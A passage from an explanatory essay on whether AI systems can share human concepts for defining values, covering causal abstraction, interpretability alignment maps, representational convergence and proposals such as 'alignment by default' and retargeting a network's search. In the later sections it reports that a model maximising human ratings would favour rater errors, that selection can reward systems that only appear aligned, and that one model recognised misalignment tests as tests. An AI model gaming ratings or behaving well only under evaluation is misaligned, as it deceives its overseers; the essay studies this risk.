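The theorem as printed omits the factor n; without it, the inflow in this example would be half the correct value. Total cholesterol fails the condition because LDL and HDL have opposite influences.

Total cholesterol can still pass the test if the list of interventions is short enough. If every patient had an HDL level of 50 and diets could change only LDL, the risk index would always be the total minus 100. Whether a variable passes the test therefore depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues also say they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model.

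### Stricter versions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If two models allow no interventions and each is certain to be in one particular state, they are exact transformations of each other, even if one describes cholesterol and the other a clock. The separate map for interventions, ω, can also hide real differences between models. Suppose that in one house the second lamp copies the state of the first, while in another house the two lamps have separate switches. If ω matches "turn on the first lamp" in the first house with "turn on both lamps" in the second, the model of each house counts as a transformation of the other.

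Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states it allows onto exactly those the high-level one allows. The match must hold under all background conditions, and every high-level state must correspond to some low-level state. A strong abstraction must also support every possible high-level intervention.

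Energy shows how demanding strong abstraction is. A one-kilogram object moving at one metre per second at a height of one metre has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. Setting its mass to two kilograms doubles both. But any pair of energies is still possible at that mass, given the right speed and height, so under the derived map this intervention corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. Doing nothing would leave the energies unchanged, so the two routes disagree. The energies are therefore not a strong abstraction of mass, speed and height, but they satisfy the weaker definition if the only interventions allowed set all three together.

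Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It also divides the low-level variables into separate groups and computes each high-level variable from its own group. The number of full cells in each half of the 100-cell box fits this pattern, but the numbers of black pixels in the upper half and the left half of a picture do not, because the halves overlap and nobody can set the two counts independently. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not, so whether the conjecture holds depends heavily on what the conditions exclude.

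A utility function U could take a constructive abstraction τ as input, because U(τ(x)) assigns a number to every microstate x. The square rules out leaf pigment as a translation of "health" but may allow several other candidates, as did the earlier requirement that a map respect the gardener's coarse rules.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to investigate which algorithm a neural network has learned. The network's activations are the low-level variables, and the steps of a proposed algorithm are the high-level ones. To test whether the two levels match, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the activations that supposedly store an intermediate result in one run, copies them into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

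A network may spread one result over many neurons, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method that first rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The function that does this, called an alignment map, must be reversible so that the researcher can change one coordinate and convert back to activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

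Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is trivial without such a restriction, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each output, every layer must have some activation that can produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables, and it must already solve the task.

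The idea can be illustrated by giving each activation state two labels, one for the value of the algorithm's intermediate variable and one for everything else about the input. Copying the first label from another run usually creates a pair of labels that no real input produces. The alignment map can assign this pair to any unused state, including one from which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The match between network and algorithm therefore comes from the choice of map and depends very little on how the network solves the task. Philosophers have debated a similar argument about whether a rock implements every computation.

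Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences about two people. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had an intermediate variable that recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With flexible maps, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects were equal, the most flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a random network.

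The experiments also show that the problem has limits. On the equality task, none of the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained recovered an algorithm that simply stored the first object, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. On the sentence task, a map trained with one set of names failed when tested on different names. Finding a perfect match in theory is therefore much easier than finding one that holds for new inputs.

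### Which maps should count

The general theorem no longer applies if the maps must be linear. In the sentence task, the accuracy of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance during training, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction in general, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

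Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one layer of a network stores two numbers. The number g is −1 in a sentence about a man and 1 in a sentence about a woman, and no later layer uses it. The number s controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". If every subject is singular, s is always −1. Now rewrite the state using g and w = s − g, which is a reversible linear change. A sentence about a man has g = −1 and w = 0. Copying g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and leaving w alone gives

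s = w + g = 0 + 1 = 1

The network now outputs "are". The map linked two numbers that the network keeps separate, and only this link makes gender seem to determine whether the verb is plural.

The paper finds such features in real language models. One of them, which a benchmark had treated as plausible, supposedly records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing this feature altered the answers as predicted, but removing the two dimensions that contained it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the feature, but it isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

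In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Icard and colleagues (2025) reply to the triviality theorem by accepting unrestricted maps as a minimal notion of implementation. A map that gives perfect control over a system shows people how to control it, but it may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who can judge whether two shapes or two faces match, and who has learned a general idea of sameness, should also be able to judge whether two arrows match. Icard and colleagues therefore prefer algorithms expressed in variables native to how the system works, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

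Testing on new inputs is sensible and would have exposed the map that failed on new names, but it can't cover every input an optimiser might find. Requiring native variables is stricter, and it assumes part of what a theory of abstraction was supposed to provide. Causal abstraction can check whether a proposed high-level variable behaves as its model predicts, but only after somebody has decided which translations count as legitimate.

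The choice of low-level variables also matters. Suppose two switches, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. They can be described without losing information by y₁, which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, which doesn't fix either new variable at a constant value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses this example to introduce a theorem about blocks of variables that each represent one concept. Rewriting each block reversibly on its own, and then reordering the variables, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Any other reversible rewriting destroys at least one. The internal format of a concept therefore doesn't matter, but the division into blocks has to be given.

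### Levels that predict themselves

A programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the voltages in the computer. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for natural processes with a similar independence from their lower levels. Given a low-level process and a coarser description of it, they formalise what it means for the description to be self-contained in its information, its response to interventions and its computations. They find such processes in standard models from statistical physics and computational neuroscience.

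For a process without memory, the informational condition is easy to write. Let Xₜ be the microstate at time t and Zₜ the higher-level description computed from it. The higher level is closed if

I(Zₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ) = 0

In other words, someone who already knows Zₜ can't predict Zₜ₊₁ any better by looking at the microstate.

Suppose that at each tick, one randomly chosen cell in the 100-cell box switches between full and empty. If 70 cells are full, the count falls to 69 with probability 0.7 and rises to 71 with probability 0.3, whichever 70 they are, so the count is closed. It is also closed under control, because filling any 70 cells leads to the same probabilities for all later counts. A planner who cares only about the count can therefore ignore the microstates. Total cholesterol lacks this property, since two patients with the same total may face different risks.

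Closure depends on the dynamics. If instead two neighbouring cells swap contents at each tick, as in the earlier example, the number of full cells in the first half of the box is not closed. It changes only when cells 50 and 51 swap and exactly one of them is full. For a randomly filled box, knowing what those two cells contain removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about the next change. The condition can thus measure how far a level is from being closed, which is useful because few real levels are perfectly closed.

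Unlike mediation and redundancy, the condition doesn't need a list of the system's parts. It also gives a clear reason to plan at one level rather than another, but it is less helpful for choosing a goal. The complete microstate is always closed, and so is a description that never changes. When one cell switches at each tick, the count alternates between odd and even, so "the count is odd" is closed and perfectly predictable, but few people would want to maximise it.

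Many things people care about are not closed. The future health of an oak depends on the weather, the soil and whether a neighbour cuts it down. A closed description has to include all of these, so closure would more naturally pick out a model of the whole garden than the variable "health". The gardener still has to choose the part of that model that matters to her.

### Notes filed by question

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation treats concepts as an efficient way of storing information. Demski, who explains the theory in *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information in full. In condensation, someone organises information in advance and later answers particular questions, so it also matters how much they have to look up for each question.

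Take the two lottery tickets from the earlier example, which show the same date and two independent numbers. Suppose the date contains 9 bits of information and each number contains 20. There are two questions, one about what each ticket shows, and three obvious ways to file the answers:

| Filing system | Read for one ticket | Read for both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One note with everything | 49 bits | 49 bits |
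| One note per ticket | 29 bits | 58 bits |
| Separate notes for the date and each number | 29 bits | 49 bits |

No system can use fewer than 29 bits for one ticket or 49 for both, because those are the entropies of the answers. Only the last system reaches both limits, by storing the date in its own note. In a follow-up essay, *condensation and relevance*, Demski calls the general property local relevance, meaning that a person can answer a typical question by retrieving a small part of the information. Ordinary compression makes the total small but may mix all the information together.

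Eisenstat's correspondence theorem concerns two people who organise the same information differently. If both filing systems come close enough to the minimum costs, the notes that all the questions in a group rely on carry approximately the same information in both systems. Each person could therefore translate the other's version of these notes, even if neither had seen the other's system.

For two questions and perfect efficiency, the proof is short. Let X₁ and X₂ be the answers, C the note that serves both questions, and N₁ and N₂ the notes that serve one question each. Perfect efficiency means that

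H(C) + H(N₁) = H(X₁)

H(C) + H(N₂) = H(X₂)

H(C) + H(N₁) + H(N₂) = H(X₁, X₂)

The notes C and N₁ determine X₁. Since together they contain no more information than X₁, X₁ also determines them. In the same way, X₂ determines C, so C is redundant over the two answers. The third equation implies that the three notes are mutually independent, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given C. This makes C a mediator as well, and so an exact natural latent, and any two such notes determine each other.

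The two theories agree in this simple case, but they make different assumptions about how efficiently the agents store information. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's only has to mediate between the parts, even if he stores it inefficiently. Condensation's correspondence theorem requires both agents to be efficient, but condensation can handle many overlapping groups of questions within one system. A note on the gardener's oak can be used for every question about that tree, a note on oaks for questions about all oaks, and a note on trees for questions about pines too. With natural latents, each of these concepts needs its own choice of parts.

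Condensation doesn't create shared concepts where the information doesn't divide cleanly. For the two lawns that match on 90 per cent of mornings, Alice can put the left lawn in the shared note and add a correction for the right, while Bob does the reverse. Each reads 1 bit for one lawn and about 1.47 bits for the other, though the minimum for either is 1 bit. Their shared notes don't match, and the theorem doesn't apply because neither system is close to the minimum for every question.

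A utility function could take a note as input, and local relevance would mean that evaluating the function takes little computation. But someone has to choose the questions and specify how the answers depend on the world, and a poor choice of questions can cause the same problems as a poor choice of parts does with natural latents.

### Variables that are functions of one another

All three approaches above keep the low-level description separate from the high-level one. People often reason about both at once, as a doctor might when considering LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together. An ordinary causal graph has trouble with this because it treats each variable as something one could set while leaving the others alone, and nobody can change total cholesterol without changing at least one component. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) note in *Factored space models* that causal graphs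 work well when the relevant variables are known and at the same level of abstraction. They propose an alternative that represents deterministic and probabilistic relationships at every level.

The model starts with a set of possible worlds built from separate factors. In the 100-cell box, each cell is a factor, and a possible world specifies the contents of every cell. A variable is any function of the possible world, so the contents of cell 17, the number of full cells in the first half and the total number of full cells can all belong to the same model. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of cell 17's contents has one cell, that of the first-half count has 50, and that of the total has 100.

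Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, as with the counts in the two halves of the box. A corresponding condition defines structural independence given a third variable. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent.

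The word "every" excludes coincidental independence. Let D be 1 if cells 1 and 2 differ and 0 otherwise. If each cell is full with probability 0.5, D is independent of cell 1. But if each is full with probability 0.6, D is 1 with probability 0.6 when cell 1 is empty and 0.4 when it is full. The histories of cell 1 and D overlap, so their independence in the first case came from the particular probabilities, not the structure.

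The histories also put variables in a causal order without drawing arrows between them. LDL's history is part of the history of total cholesterol, so LDL can count as upstream of the total even though the two are related by definition. A utility function can be included as another function of the possible world, and its history contains the factors that can affect it.

This makes factored space models a good language for higher-level variables, but it doesn't determine which ones to use. The number of full cells has the same history as a utility function that assigns a random number to every microstate. The factors are also a choice. If cells 1 and 2 are each full with probability 0.5, somebody could use cell 1 and D as the factors instead, and cell 2 would then depend on both. This is the same change of description as in the two-switch example. If the probabilities were 0.6, cell 1 and D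 would no longer be independent, so this choice of factors would not fit the data.

### What each approach leaves open

Each approach can supply an input for a utility function once a person has made certain choices, and the choices differ:

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | A low-level causal model, a proposed high-level model and a map between them | Both models give the same results for the allowed interventions | The high-level variables, the interventions and the kinds of map to accept |
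| Computational closure | A low-level process and a coarser description of it | The coarser level can be predicted and controlled without the details below it | Which closed level to use, and which of its variables matter |
| Condensation | Agreed questions and probabilities, and two nearly efficient ways of storing the answers | The notes shared by the same questions approximately match | The questions, and how their answers relate to the world |
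| Factored space models | A set of possible worlds built from independent factors | Variables with separate histories are independent under all probabilities that fit the factors | The factors, and which functions of them to care about |

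## Whether different minds form the same concepts

The choices these approaches leave to people would be less worrying if most minds made them in much the same way. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind in the same environment come to use nearly the same abstractions. A theory of such abstractions would help define a person's values only if those abstractions include the concepts she values.

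### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that summaries far smaller than a full description of the world can still be good for prediction. The second is that a wide variety of minds find the same summaries, and the third is that everyday human concepts are among them. The third could fail even if the others hold, because all minds might share "energy" and "volume" while only humans have "garden".

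*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) separates the question of whether different minds form the same abstractions from the mathematics used to describe them. Shared abstractions might exist even if redundant or conserved information turned out to be a poor way to describe them.

Some version of the first claim is uncontroversial, since programmers can work without knowing the voltages in their computers. But the theorems don't guarantee that summaries will be small. A monastery that copies a million-page library without error satisfies a deterministic constraint, just as a gas with a fixed energy does. Wentworth had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that such constraints leave only a few numbers, but he now thinks this is arguably false in general.

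The usual argument for the second claim is that minds need to predict similar things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, and a dog or a robot filming the chase would need to know them too. The mouse has no use for the position of each of the cat's hairs, because their effects disappear into noise before they reach it. Minds can still learn different parts of a shared set of concepts. One engineer may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

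This flexibility makes the claim hard to refute, since a concept that some mind lacks may just be one it hasn't needed. *Key Claims* therefore lists a further claim, that the shared set of concepts is roughly discrete. If it weren't, a mind could track a × speed + b × temperature for any numbers a and b, and every concept would have endless near-duplicates. A machine might learn a near-duplicate of "healthy", agree with the gardener about almost every tree, and go wrong only when it optimised for it.

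People learn words quickly, which is some evidence for discreteness. A yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, so three examples can single out one of at most eight candidate meanings. The microstates of the 100-cell box can be sorted into a category and its complement in 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways, and a learner who considered all of them would need more than 10³⁰ examples. A child who learns "oak" from a handful of examples must have started with a short list of candidate meanings. But that list may come from the human brain and not from the world, so we can infer little about other minds from it.

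### Agents with different goals

Minds might also form different concepts because they want different things. *Natural Abstraction* (2023) studies this using a game in which an agent sees the state of the world and writes down one of k messages. The agent later chooses an act knowing only the message, and its utility depends on the state and the act. How it sorts states into messages represents its abstractions, and the question is when agents with different utility functions prefer the same sorting.

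If utility can depend on the state and the act in any way, one way of sorting the states is rarely at least as good as another for every agent. The statistician David Blackwell proved that every agent does at least as well with sorting A as with sorting B exactly when B's message can be produced from A's, perhaps by adding noise. If it can, an agent with A's message can produce B's and act on that. If it can't, some utility function depends on a distinction that A loses, and an agent with that utility function does better with B. Knowing the number of full cells in the box is therefore at least as good for every agent as knowing only whether that number is odd. But when two different sortings divide the states into the same number of groups, neither message can be produced from the other, so each sorting is better for some agent.

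More agreement is possible if agents care only about outcomes and acts lead to outcomes in the same way for all of them. One of the essay's examples works like an orchard with four types of soil and five types of weather, where all 20 combinations are equally likely. A grower can get whichever fruit she wants by matching the fertiliser to the soil, which fails one time in a hundred, or by matching the planting date to the weather, which never fails. A mismatch gives no fruit.

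A grower whose notebook allows only four different symbols should record the soil, which gets her the fruit she wants 99 per cent of the time. Recording the weather would work only 80 per cent of the time, because four symbols can't distinguish five types of weather. With five symbols, she should record the weather, which always works. This is true whether she wants apples or pears. But the soil and the weather are independent, so the best four-symbol record shares no information with the best five-symbol record.

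The example is a warning that all human-sized minds could agree on a set of concepts that a much larger mind has no use for. In another of the essay's examples, all agents prefer the same sorting when they have 4 messages, agents with different goals disagree when they have 5 to 13, and they agree again at 14. That case is more encouraging because the best sortings with 5 or more messages all subdivide the shared 4-message sorting, so the larger minds keep the smaller minds' distinctions.

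Wentworth has a partial answer to the worry about size. A botanist can reason about how oaks' shared genome makes one oak informative about another without having memorized the genome. So a mind may be able to refer to a summary too big for it to store. *Natural Abstraction* calls this intuitively compelling but points out that nobody has modelled how far this ability extends.

The essay also proves a weaker result that covers many more worlds. Suppose no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one an agent wants. If one sorting lets agents bring about everything that another does, up to a relabelling of the outcomes, it is at least as good for them on average. Agents will therefore tend to favour abstractions that give them more control, whatever they want to control. This excludes useless abstractions but may leave many useful ones. The model also treats the world as a list of states,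 with no parts or distances, so it can't represent that a cat's hairs stop mattering a few metres away.

### Brains and neural networks

*Key Claims* reports mixed evidence from animals and older neural networks. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle. These neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of some animals but not others. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on a small algebra task learned different representations, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

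In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that networks' representations, the lists of numbers they compute from inputs, become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on images and another on text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two features of the usual method inflate the similarity of large networks. The first is width, the number of numbers in a representation. Suppose two networks respond to n inputs with pure Gaussian noise, each producing d independent numbers with a variance of 1. Any number from one network will have a small accidental covariance with any number from the other, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the total is

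d²/(n − 1)

Centred kernel alignment, a common measure that compares all the relations among the inputs at once, divides a total like this by a measure of how strongly each network's numbers vary together. For pure noise, the score is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is how many numbers each network produces per input. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score about 0.09 if d is 100 and about 0.5 if d is 1,000.

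Depth is also a problem, because researchers don't know which layers of two networks should match. They often compare every pair and report the best score, which tends to rise with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this increase but doesn't remove it.

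Another measure counts how many of each input's k nearest neighbours, the inputs with the most similar representations, are the same in both networks. With n inputs, unrelated networks share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, regardless of the networks' width. For ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, this is about 1 per cent.

Gröger and colleagues correct any such measure by shuffling. If the inputs are photographs for one network and their captions for the other, they pair each photograph with a random caption and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many repetitions give a threshold τ that unrelated pairs rarely exceed. A score s at or below τ becomes 0, and a higher one becomes

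(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2.

After this correction, the convergence seen in global measures largely disappears. Networks trained on different kinds of data still agree significantly about which inputs are neighbours, but the distances between neighbours don't converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle instead of Plato, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

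### Shared neighbours and shared concepts

Two networks can largely agree about which things are neighbours without having the same concepts. Suppose both arrange 100 plants in a line by height. One spaces them evenly, while the other leaves a wide gap between the 50th and the 51st, with shrubs on one side and trees on the other. Their lists of each plant's ten nearest neighbours overlap by 97 per cent on average, but only the second network has anything like a boundary between shrubs and trees. That boundary depends on the distances between plants, and Gröger and colleagues found no convergence in distances.

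A low similarity score doesn't rule out a shared concept either. Two networks might both contain a variable for "tree" among a thousand others that have nothing in common, and an overall comparison could easily miss it. The theorem about natural latents requires only that one agent's variable be a function of the other's, which the score doesn't test. A more direct test would be to look for a particular variable in several networks and check whether the networks still agree on unusual cases, such as a dormant oak or a painted one.

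Stakenborg (2026) argues in *An Ontology of Representations* that shared data is enough to explain why the networks agree. People photograph things that interest them and write about the same things, so an image model and a language model both learn from a human selection of the world. She adds that researchers tend to notice the features that match. Many networks have edge detectors, which is unsurprising because an edge detector is close to the best possible way to encode a small patch of an image. Other neurons respond to odd combinations, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and these vary from one model to another.

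A commenter on Stakenborg's essay replied with results from models that learn which items tend to occur close together in time. The model reached 97 per cent training accuracy on a body of text small enough to memorise, but learned nothing that carried over to new novels. It reached only 42.75 per cent on a larger body of text, but learned concepts that carried over. Shuffling the order of events removed 95 per cent of the signal, so the model had learned something about sequence. The same training signal also worked on gene activity data, raising performance on one test from 0.534 to 0.902 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

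Nobody has reviewed these figures. They suggest that pressure to compress affects whether a model forms general concepts at all, a claim both sides could accept. But the fact that a method works on both novels and genes doesn't show that a mind that learned from novels would form the same concepts as one that learned from genes.

### Observers' choices in physics

Stakenborg accepts the theorems about natural latents but objects to assuming that the important variables in the real world generally satisfy the theorems' conditions. She begins with the gas, which should be the easiest case for Wentworth. To define the entropy of a classical gas, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells and count them, and classical physics doesn't determine how big the cells should be.

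Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on the choice of cells, because it is about energy, volume and the number of particles, which are the same whatever the cells. Differences in entropy between states with the same number of particles don't change either if the cells for each particle are halved in size, because this adds one bit per particle to the entropy of every state. The quantities an observer should track do depend on the time of the prediction. Just after a loud clap, someone who wants to predict the pressure at one end of a box should track the sound wave, and the three permanent quantities are enough only once it has died away. But an alien making the same prediction would have to track the wave too.

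Stakenborg also points out that the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time. To explain why entropy rises, physicists must also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This leaves a gap in any attempt to derive the gas laws from mechanics alone. But all observers share the same early universe, so the gap gives them no reason to form different concepts.

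She points out that temperature has no single microscopic definition, because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature while their parts behave quite differently. A natural latent doesn't need a single definition, since the function that computes it can differ from system to system. But the difficulty remains for a single general concept of temperature, and the theory hasn't yet explained how such general concepts relate to particular cases.

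The essay's broader argument is that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and that these theories don't merge smoothly. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where rays of light focus. Wave optics avoids the infinity, but the pattern of fringes there is easiest to understand by using both theories together. A model trained only on quantum simulations might therefore develop concepts with no counterpart in ours, and training one model on everything might produce a patchwork too.

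This is a good argument against a single final ontology for all minds, but the gardener only needs a machine that models gardens to have the concept "oak", whether or not a quantum model would. Stakenborg allows that systems trained on human data may well go on learning human concepts, but she thinks this depends on how people happen to train them and would give less assurance if the training changed.

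### Love, humour and consciousness

The case for shared concepts seems strongest for things like trees and gases, and weaker for many of the things people value most. A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* accepts that natural abstractions exist, except for those that depend on the architecture of a particular mind. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. Human instincts evolved over a long and partly accidental history, so a different kind of mind would have little reason to develop them independently.

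One reply is that these concepts are useful for predicting people. Cars exist only because humans made them, yet any mind that wants to predict traffic needs the concept of a car. Love affects where people live, what they sing about and whom they visit in hospital, so a single variable could explain much behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. An alien living among humans would therefore have good reason to learn the concept of love.

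The concept it learned might still be the wrong one. A machine that predicts laughter needs a variable for whatever makes people laugh, which includes tickling and nitrous oxide as well as jokes, but someone who values humour doesn't want more nitrous oxide. The machine could presumably learn to separate humour from other causes of laughter using what people say about them, but then it would be relying on human testimony to draw the boundary.

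Consciousness is an even harder case because two observers could agree on every prediction about an animal's behaviour and brain, yet disagree about whether it feels pain. No further observation of the animal would settle the disagreement, so a theory that selects variables for their predictive value can't determine which observer is right.

Another commenter answered the objection by arguing that building a system like a human mind would make it more likely to have human concepts of value, but wouldn't make it easier for people to point to those concepts inside it. He thinks good outcomes require people to be able to do this. He is right that a shared architecture wouldn't help with that, but the system must have the concepts before anyone can point to them.

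The first commenter also worries about how values change. People revise what they care about as they learn and reflect, and the direction they take seems to depend on the kind of mind they have. A machine that copied today's concept of love and extended it to new situations in its own way might end up with a concept no human would reach. He thinks a machine with a different architecture would need an indirect goal, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He doubts that a machine would form that concept without being taught it. Even if it did, he finds it hard to imagine how anyone would get the machine to pursue it.

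### How a mind comes to represent the world

Wentworth and Lorell's research starts partly from physical systems and partly from neural networks. On the network side, they would like to train networks with different architectures on images or video of real physical systems, find out what information the networks pass around internally and in what format, and look for recurring patterns. A law describing how structure in the data becomes structure in the network would let them work backwards from a trained network to the natural abstractions in the world. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, they call this area "wide open" and say they understand it less well than the physical side.

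One tool they expect to need is singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns. A commenter objected that the standard version describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real networks and evolution start at one point and improve in small steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, the commenter estimates that a step-by-step learner needs about e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the method. If the solution instead divides into pieces that each help a little on their own, and the largest piece has 50 parts, the number is about e^(50c). With c = 0.1, these come to about 10⁴³ steps and 150 steps. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but one known example of the problem is learning, from labelled cases, whether an even number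 of cells in some unknown subset of the 100-cell box are full. The ideal learner would soon identify the subset, but if the subset is large, a network trained in the usual way would in practice never find it.

Two minds with the same data, the same goals and enough memory could therefore still form different concepts because they learn differently. Wentworth's version of the hypothesis allows for this to some extent. According to *Key Claims*, he expects convergence among "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which include brains and today's neural networks but not the ideal learner.

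## Ways to define values without a general theory of abstraction

Several proposals seem to define values without a general theory of abstraction, which would mean that such a theory is not a true bottleneck. Engineers could let a trained system learn a concept such as "tree" from data and then define its goal in terms of that concept. They could also define values over computations, regardless of what the universe is made of, or as whatever a person would conclude after long reflection. Sceptics doubt that such things have exact definitions.

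### Alignment by default

Many image-recognition networks contain a neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees, even though nobody wrote a definition of "tree" for them. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asks whether ordinary training could likewise produce a concept of human values, and then a system that pursues it. He puts the chance at about 10 per cent.

The first part of Wentworth's estimate is a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a network trained to predict should learn the concepts "tree" and "human", and he thinks humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

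The second part concerns further training on data about what people want. A system that already represents human values can predict such data well by using that representation. Wentworth gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the first part succeeds, or 7 to 14 per cent overall.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* explains the low figure with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. People who rate a system's behaviour make predictable errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. A system that maximises this concept will favour the cases that people get wrong.

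Wentworth hopes that if the ratings are noisy enough, the system might settle on human values before it works out how people produce the ratings. Suppose the gardener marks trees as healthy or sick from their photos and presses the wrong button 30 per cent of the time. Health and greenness in the photo disagree for 11 per cent of trees. The system allows for the gardener's errors and starts with 1,000 equally plausible concepts. One is health, and each of the others applies to a random half of the trees. The system could also construct the concept "looks green in the photo", but that concept starts out 1,000 times less plausible than health because it is more complicated.

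On average, each mark gives 0.19 bits of evidence for health over an unrelated concept, and 0.054 bits for greenness over health. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 10 bits, so the learner favours health after about 50 marks and switches to greenness after about 190. With a slip rate of 10 per cent, these numbers fall to about 10 and 36. The learner has to stop training between the two points, and Wentworth concedes that in practice such a window may not exist. In this example, the window disappears if the learner already has a concept for how trees look to the gardener. A network trained on human writing probably has an equivalent concept, since it needs to predict what people say about their values.

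Even if the method worked, nobody could be sure that it had. People would presumably try several kinds of training and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, but this would also favour systems that only appear to behave well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, describes an Anthropic model that scored 0 per cent for misalignment in the company's tests but had identified them as tests.

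Success would be unusually valuable because the system would pursue the concept itself, not an approximation whose errors might grow as the system designed its successors. The approach also wouldn't require a theory of abstraction. But it would require the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold for human values, and people would be relying on luck.

### Retargeting the search

People could avoid the trouble with ratings by finding the right concept inside a network and making it the goal directly. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the network contains both a usable concept and a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Someone with good enough tools for reading networks would find the concept and the place where the search process stores its goal, then replace that goal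 with the concept.

Wentworth thinks people would probably have to write the target in the network's internal language instead of choosing a ready-made concept, and that "what the user intends" may be easier to express there than "human values". They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, so that the system never becomes powerful with a different goal. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and the target might stop working when the system changed its ontology.

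In the comments, Rohin Shah doubted that the search process would be separable. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its skill must lie in which plans it considers, and changing the goal may not change which ones it considers. Wentworth replied that the shortcuts that produce good plans often depend on the environment and not the goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. People also take on new goals all the time. For example, within two years, one man Wentworth knows found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party.

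Another commenter offered Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts help it win, as a counterexample. Its table of solved endgames would be useless to a player who only wanted to keep as many pawns as possible. By the same reasoning, a system retargeted to human values might be much less capable than rivals that kept their original goals. Shah eventually accepted Wentworth's design as plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialised. *Highlights*, a digest of the exchange, calls it unfortunate that the participants had no agreed names for the structures they were discussing.

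### Which part of the network is the concept

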